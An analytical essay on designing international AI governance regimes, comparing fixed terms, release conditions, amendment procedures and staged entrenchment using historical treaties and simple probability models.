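Suppose the founding rules of an AI regime have a 20% chance of containing a grave error. A closed regime can never change its rules, so it has an 80% chance of turning out well, however long it lasts. An open regime has an amendment procedure that would fix any such error at once. But each year there is a 0.5% chance that its members use the procedure to end the restraint when they shouldn't. Its chance of turning out well over T years is 0.995 to the power of T, and the two regimes are equally good when

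T = ln(0.8) / ln(0.995) ≈ 45 years

The closed regime does better only over longer periods than this. Over a century, the open regime's chance falls to 61%.

The example assumes that a grave error is as bad as losing the restraint, that the closed regime never fails in any other way, and that a rule that is right at the start stays right. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | The closed regime does better after |
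|---|---|
| None | 45 years |
| The founding rules have a 5% chance of a grave error | 10 years |
| The founding rules have a 50% chance of a grave error | 138 years |
| The yearly chance of wrongly ending the restraint is 0.1% | 223 years |
| The yearly chance of wrongly ending the restraint is 2% | 11 years |
| Amendments fix only half of grave errors | 23 years |
| A grave error is half as bad as losing the restraint | 21 years |
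| Good rules have a 0.3% chance each year of becoming gravely wrong | 111 years |
| Good rules have a 0.5% chance each year of becoming gravely wrong | Never |
| The chance of wrongly ending the restraint halves every ten years | Never |

A closed regime with a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop catching dangerous training runs within years, as methods improved. A general ban on building superintelligence would become outdated much more slowly. This is a reason to make technical limits easy to change, even if the regime's founders want its main purpose to be almost impossible to change.

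### What constitutions entrench

Germany's Basic Law was written in 1949 with the 1933 vote for the Enabling Act in mind. Parliament can change most of it with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and has done so more than sixty times. But Article 79 forbids amendments that affect certain basic principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule.

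Several of these principles protect people's ability to correct everything else. An AI regime could do the same by entrenching its members' right to review the ban and the requirement to publish inspection results, rather than the ban itself.

Entrenchment can also protect a terrible rule. The US Constitution originally forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Because this protection had an end date, Congress was able to ban the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

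Even an unamendable clause depends on judges and officials who are willing to enforce it. If nearly everyone came to see the clause as a disaster, they could stop obeying it or adopt a new constitution. AI systems that enforced the clause regardless would remove this last resort, so the clause's founders would need to be much surer that it was right.

Requiring a large majority makes it harder both to abandon a good rule and to correct a bad one, but repeated votes can make bad rules easier to correct while keeping good ones hard to abandon. Suppose nine governments vote on whether to repeal a rule. Each has an independent 80% chance of voting for repeal if the rule is bad, and a 20% chance if it is good. If repeal needs five votes, they have a 98% chance of repealing a bad rule and a 2% chance of repealing a good one. If it needs seven, the chances are 74% and 0.03%. If they hold three separate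 votes, each needing seven in favor, the chances are 98% and 0.1%.

The drawback is delay, since a bad rule might survive until the third vote. Real governments would often repeat their earlier votes, so the gain would also be smaller than this.

### Four ways to leave room for change

The proposals for AI differ in who could change the rules, and in what happens if nobody agrees.

| Design | Who decides | If members disagree | Can a member withdraw? |
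|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, as in Intelsat for AGI | Members negotiate new terms by a deadline, which may depend on an expert committee | The draft treaty has no rule for this | The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause |
| Conditions for release, as in the US–China halt | The Executive Council | The halt continues | Yes, with a year's notice and after giving up its large clusters |
| Change only by approved means | Whoever the founding rules give a vote | The existing rule continues | Only if the founding rules allow it |
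| Stability added in stages | Whoever holds power at each stage | The regime stays at its current stage | Probably easily at first, and less easily later |

#### A fixed term

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary as one way to keep options open. Designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and Forethought expects people to do it much better after more thought and with AGI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty therefore gives members until five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest, to agree on permanent terms.

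Under the draft treaty that Forethought published, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft's definition of AGI is so demanding that the experts might argue for years, and someone who wanted to delay the deadline could keep finding tasks that AI couldn't do. Appointing the committee is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose the experts alone. The 2045 limit would end the argument, unless members amended the treaty to postpone that limit.

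Intelsat's founders planned their interim period more carefully. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members aimed to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. The interim terms would continue until the new ones took effect, and any member could leave with three months' notice.

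The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that the new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, which was more than three years late. According to Forethought, American negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible to make the most of their technological lead. Letting old terms continue avoids a gap in the rules, but it gives whoever benefits from the old terms a reason to delay new ones.

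#### Conditions for release

Scher and colleagues propose a halt with no end date. Before lifting it, they suggest requiring the record in alignment research, expert agreement and global project described earlier, along with strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. Each extra condition would make lifting the halt less likely. If the world had an independent 70% chance of meeting each condition within thirty years, it would have a 24% chance of meeting all four suggested conditions and an 8% chance of meeting all seven.

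The draft's articles on duration and amendment contain none of these conditions. Lifting the halt would therefore require an amendment approved by the United States, China and any later members of the Executive Council. Other countries could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their recommendations.

If the two governments disagreed, the halt would continue. Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could shorten it if the problem proved easy, whereas a five-year pause might end too soon. Continuing the halt is a good default while superintelligence remains dangerous, but it would also let one government prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed.

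A more serious difficulty is knowing whether the alignment methods work. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Nobody would build such systems during the halt, so years of success with weaker ones might be poor evidence that the methods would work on them. The council could reduce the danger by raising the training limit in small steps and checking the results of each, but one of those steps could still allow a system that fails beyond recovery.

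A country could withdraw if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles this way in 2019, citing Russian violations. That treaty also had no end date.

The requirement to surrender large clusters and chipmaking equipment would make leaving the halt much harder. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them if a member left. New chips could also require several countries' approval to keep running. These measures would restrain a reckless government, but also one that was leaving because its partner had become a dictatorship.

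#### Change only by approved means

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, AI inspectors could keep enforcing a ban despite a coup, bribes or a gradual loss of interest, and stop only if two-thirds of the member countries' voters chose to end it.

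Somebody would have to decide which votes were valid. If the inspectors accepted every official result, a government could falsify one. If they could reject a vote as unfair, they would have the power to overrule elections. People could give that power to a court instead, but anyone who wanted to control the ban would then try to capture the court.

Moral reflection would be even harder to use because there is no obvious way to tell when it has finished. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that protecting an open process might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values. MacAskill, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), writes that if lock-in will happen anyway, the values that guide the future should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". But he would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

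The procedure also has to limit how much people decide at once. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* dismisses immediately settling every aspect of the future by a binding vote of all humanity as unworkable in practice. A reversible vote on one rule would require far less foresight.

#### Stability added in stages

Founders could also begin with a regime that was easy to change and gradually make it more stable. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be easier because the founders could start without all the necessary resources or technology, and without knowing exactly what they wanted to preserve.

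A change to the first example shows why waiting might help. Suppose the founding rules still have a 20% chance of containing a grave error, but reviewers now have only a 10% chance each year of finding it. If the members allow amendments for 14 years and then close the regime, it has about an 89% chance of turning out well. This is better than the 80% chance from closing it immediately, and better than leaving it open for a century. But closing it helps only if the rules stay right afterwards, which is unlikely while AI is changing quickly.

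The danger of this approach is that each small step may look harmless. Finnveden and colleagues note that there might be no sharp point at which lock-in happens, so opponents might never get a clear chance to stop it. Members could guard against this by requiring as large a majority to entrench a rule as to repeal it. A government with 55% support then could not entrench a rule that takes an 80% vote to repeal.

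### Would a temporary regime stay temporary?

An AI project that controlled the chips, the monitors and the only frontier models would be especially well placed to keep extending its own term, and so reach the lock-in escape velocity that MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) also describes. If its lead grew, as the American lead in satellites did not, its leaders would have less reason each year to compromise.

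Temporary arrangements can also become permanent without anyone seizing power. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. West Germany's founders meant the Basic Law to last only until the country reunited, but Germany kept it in 1990. Germans could accept this because they could still amend it and vote out their government, but the people bound by an AI regime might be unable to do either.

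A better default could give the project's leaders a reason to negotiate rather than stall. If members missed the deadline for new terms, the project would lose its right to train more capable models, but the ban on outsiders would continue so that nobody else would be free to race. This would work only if the other members could enforce it, perhaps with the kill switches described earlier. It would do little if the project already had superintelligence, because its leaders might not need another model.

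### Preparing for the end date

A firm end date creates the opposite problem. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep an agreement. Each gains 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In the final year, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both break it. Because both can foresee this, they have no reason to keep it the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they break the agreement from the start.

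Two countries can both gain from keeping an agreement that has no known final year. If each expects the other to respond to cheating by breaking the agreement from then on, both do better by keeping it as long as there is at least a 50% chance each year that it will continue. But that threat would not deter a country that expected to win permanent dominance by cheating and so did not fear later punishment.

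Countries could obey an AI agreement until its last day and still prepare for its end. They could buy chips for permitted work, build power stations and keep researchers available. A country with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could do 10²⁶ FLOP within about 23 days of the limits ending. One with a million could do it in less than three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in use shortens the time others would have to stop a violator. If members had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI in the meantime.

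If the training limits ended when certain conditions were met, rather than on a fixed date, governments would still have an incentive to prepare. As alignment research improved, they would see the end of the limits approaching and might start buying chips. A safer approach would be to set an end date for the regime's voting rules and leadership, but not for its training limits. Members could then renegotiate who was in charge without starting a race. They could raise the limits later, in steps, and only for a jointly monitored project. But countries excluded from that project would have no date after which they could build their own, and would have to rely on its members to let them in.
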